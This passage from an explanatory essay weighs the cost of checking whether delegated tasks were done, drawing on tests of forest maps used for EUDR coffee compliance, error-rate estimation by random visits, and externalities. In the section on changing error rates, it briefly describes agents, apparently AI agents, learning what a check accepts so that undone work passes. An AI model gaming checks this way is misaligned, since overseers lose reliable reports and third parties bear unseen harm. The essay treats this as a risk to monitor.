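Space Intelligence's *Comparing Forest Maps for EUDR Compliance at Farm Level* tested three maps on 541 coffee fields in Brazil. Experts had first judged each field from sharp satellite images. The company also estimated that only about 1,300 of Brazil's 2 million hectares of coffee were on newly cleared land. The last column below uses that figure and assumes that the share of fields is the same as the share of land:

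| Forest map | Cleared fields passed | Compliant fields rejected | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapBiomas, a Brazilian land-cover map | 65% | 12% | 527 |
| The EU's map, second version | 1% | 14% | 217 |
| Space Intelligence's own map | 0% | 3% | 46 |

The last column also gives the ratio of $L$ to $W$ above which rejecting every flagged field is worthwhile, ignoring the price of the check. With the EU's map, the loss from missing one cleared field would have to be more than 217 times the loss from wrongly dropping a compliant one.

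Space Intelligence sells its map, so an outside test would be more convincing. The estimate of cleared land is also very uncertain, though deforestation appears to be rare elsewhere too. *EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) due diligence assessment across coffee farms in Zimbabwe*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that more than 99% of the mapped farms were free of deforestation.

The test also covered only coffee grown in full sun, which is relatively easy to tell from forest. In Mexico, researchers compared available maps with 600 coffee plots, many of them decades old. Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025) reports that the maps made three quarters of the plots look non-compliant.

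Using several services doesn't solve this problem. *Compliance in every cup* (Patterson, 2026) describes a test of six deforestation-detection services in Honduras. At more than 80% of the sites, all six found no deforestation. At each remaining site, at least one service flagged deforestation, but never all six. An operator could therefore pass the plots that every service cleared and review the rest.

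Satellite checks need that review as a supplement. Dated images with finer detail or an official land record may show that a farm existed before 2021, and a visitor can look for old coffee trees. Relying on visits alone would be slow. Space Intelligence's *Mission Report Vietnam* describes a six-day trip on which three staff and some local experts aimed for about ten farms a day but couldn't reach many of the farmers because it was harvest time. At ten farms a day, such a team would need 140 days to visit the 1,400 or so fields that the EU's map would flag out of 10,000 in Brazil.

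Better plot records can reduce the number of reviews. COSA's *EUDR* (2025), a presentation on the Honduran study, reports that replacing a farm's outline with a fixed four-hectare area around a point noticeably increased the deforestation the services detected. Small errors in the outline made little difference, and an ordinary phone's GPS was probably accurate enough.

### Estimating unknown error rates

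The formula requires error rates that operators don't know beforehand. Published rates may not help much, as the difference between Brazil and Mexico suggests. They can also be too optimistic. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to map crops such as coffee and oil palm. The model found 87% of these crops in test data that the team had set aside, but only 66% in an independent validation.

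Operators can estimate their own rates by double-checking random tasks. In the example at the start, the sensor would pass 9,460 of 10,000 tasks and reject 540. The operator could then do the following:

1. Send inspectors to 300 random passes and 100 random rejections.
2. Scale up the results. If 5 of the 300 passes turn out to be undone, there are probably about 158 undone tasks among all the passes. If 65 of the 100 rejections are undone, there are about 351 among all the rejections.
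3. Divide the undone tasks that passed by all the undone tasks. This gives 158 out of 509, or 31%, close to the true false-pass rate of 30%.

The visits would cost \$24,000 at \$60 each, or \$2.40 per task. The estimate of the sensor's false-pass rate is rough, because finding 5 undone tasks in 300 is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 13% to 51%. If a false pass costs \$2,000, the estimate is still precise enough to choose between the sensor alone and the person alone, because the sensor would cost between \$30 and \$93 per task and the person about \$112.50. If a false pass costs \$20,000, the sensor could cost between \$122 and \$748 per task and the person about \$157.50, so the operator would need more visits to choose between them.

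The inspectors also have to be more accurate than the person in the example. An inspector who wrongly rejects 5% of finished work would report about 20 undone tasks among the 300 passes when only 5 are undone, making the sensor look much worse than it is. Having a second inspector check those 20 before they are counted would remove most of the mistakes.

Self-reports are not a safe basis for estimating the share of tasks left undone. USPS OIG's *Field Operations Service Review* (2025) found 133,863 pieces of delayed mail at 20 post offices, which had reported only 28% of that amount.

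### When the error rates change

Error rates can also change after the operator has measured them, as agents or the people they hire learn what the check accepts. Suppose the sensor's false-pass rate rises from 30% to 60%. With human review of the rejections and $L$ at \$2,000, the expected cost rises from \$38.69 to about \$66 per task. The operator spends less on reviews, because the sensor rejects 3.9% of tasks instead of 5.4%.

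Random visits to passed tasks can reveal the change, but slowly. The share of passed tasks that weren't done would rise only from 1.6% to 3.1%, and an operator would need roughly 500 visits to have a good chance of noticing. At 25 visits a month, that is more than a year and a half. An operator should therefore measure again whenever the agent gets a new model or the payment terms change, rather than wait for the monthly sample to show a problem. Random visits remain useful in between because they help keep the chance of getting caught high enough to deter cheating.

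People may also switch to something that the check doesn't cover. In January 2026, the EU's deforestation rules didn't apply to soluble coffee, and the European Forest Institute (2026) warned that producers might divert non-compliant beans to it. Better data on the plots where the beans were grown wouldn't prevent that.

Some changes help the operator. After audits of 72 US post offices, improper scans at the office fell at 58 of them. The auditors had picked offices with poor records, so some would probably have improved anyway. The problem remained common nationwide, with carriers making about 1.1 million scans at their own offices in February 2025.

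### Harm that the operator doesn't pay for

The most serious objection is that an operator will naturally count only its own losses in $L$ and $W$. Suppose a false pass costs the operator \$2,000 and a neighbour another \$18,000. The operator would choose the sensor with human review, at \$38.69 per task. When the neighbour's losses are included, that choice costs about \$340 per task, more than twice as much as sending a person every time. The formula gives the better answer only if the law or a contract makes the operator pay for the neighbour's losses, or if the operator chooses to count them.

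Wrong rejections have the same problem. A coffee buyer who can easily find another supplier may treat $W$ as zero, and then has no reason to pay for a better map or to review a flagged plot. A farmer whom the map wrongly flags might lose customers outside the EU as well as in it. *EU deforestation law to force compliance even on non-EU coffee supply chains* (Angel, 2026) reports a finding by the non-profit Trase that, for suppliers that ship most of their coffee to the EU, applying the EU's rules to all of it is often cheaper than running two separate supply chains.

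Some farmers may be excluded before they are checked at all. According to the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, 85% of coffee growers in Honduras have no tools for tracing their crop and so might no longer be able to sell it in Europe. Patterson argues that farmers need a way to correct false positives. If buyers had to pay for those corrections, they would have a reason to choose a map that produced fewer false positives.

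Other harms, such as a death or a poisoned village well, have no sensible price. For these, an operator can set a limit on how often the harm may go undetected, then choose the cheapest check that meets it. Suppose the limit is one undetected failure in 10,000 tasks. If agents fail at 5% of tasks, the check can miss at most 0.2% of the failures. The sensor and the person together would miss 1.5% if their errors were independent, so using both on every task wouldn't be enough. Agents would have to succeed about 99.3% of the time for that combination to meet the limit.

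The formula can't determine what the limit should be, and the people at risk should have a say in it. If no affordable check meets the limit, the operator shouldn't give the task to an agent unless something physically prevents the harm, such as a valve that can't release a dangerous dose.
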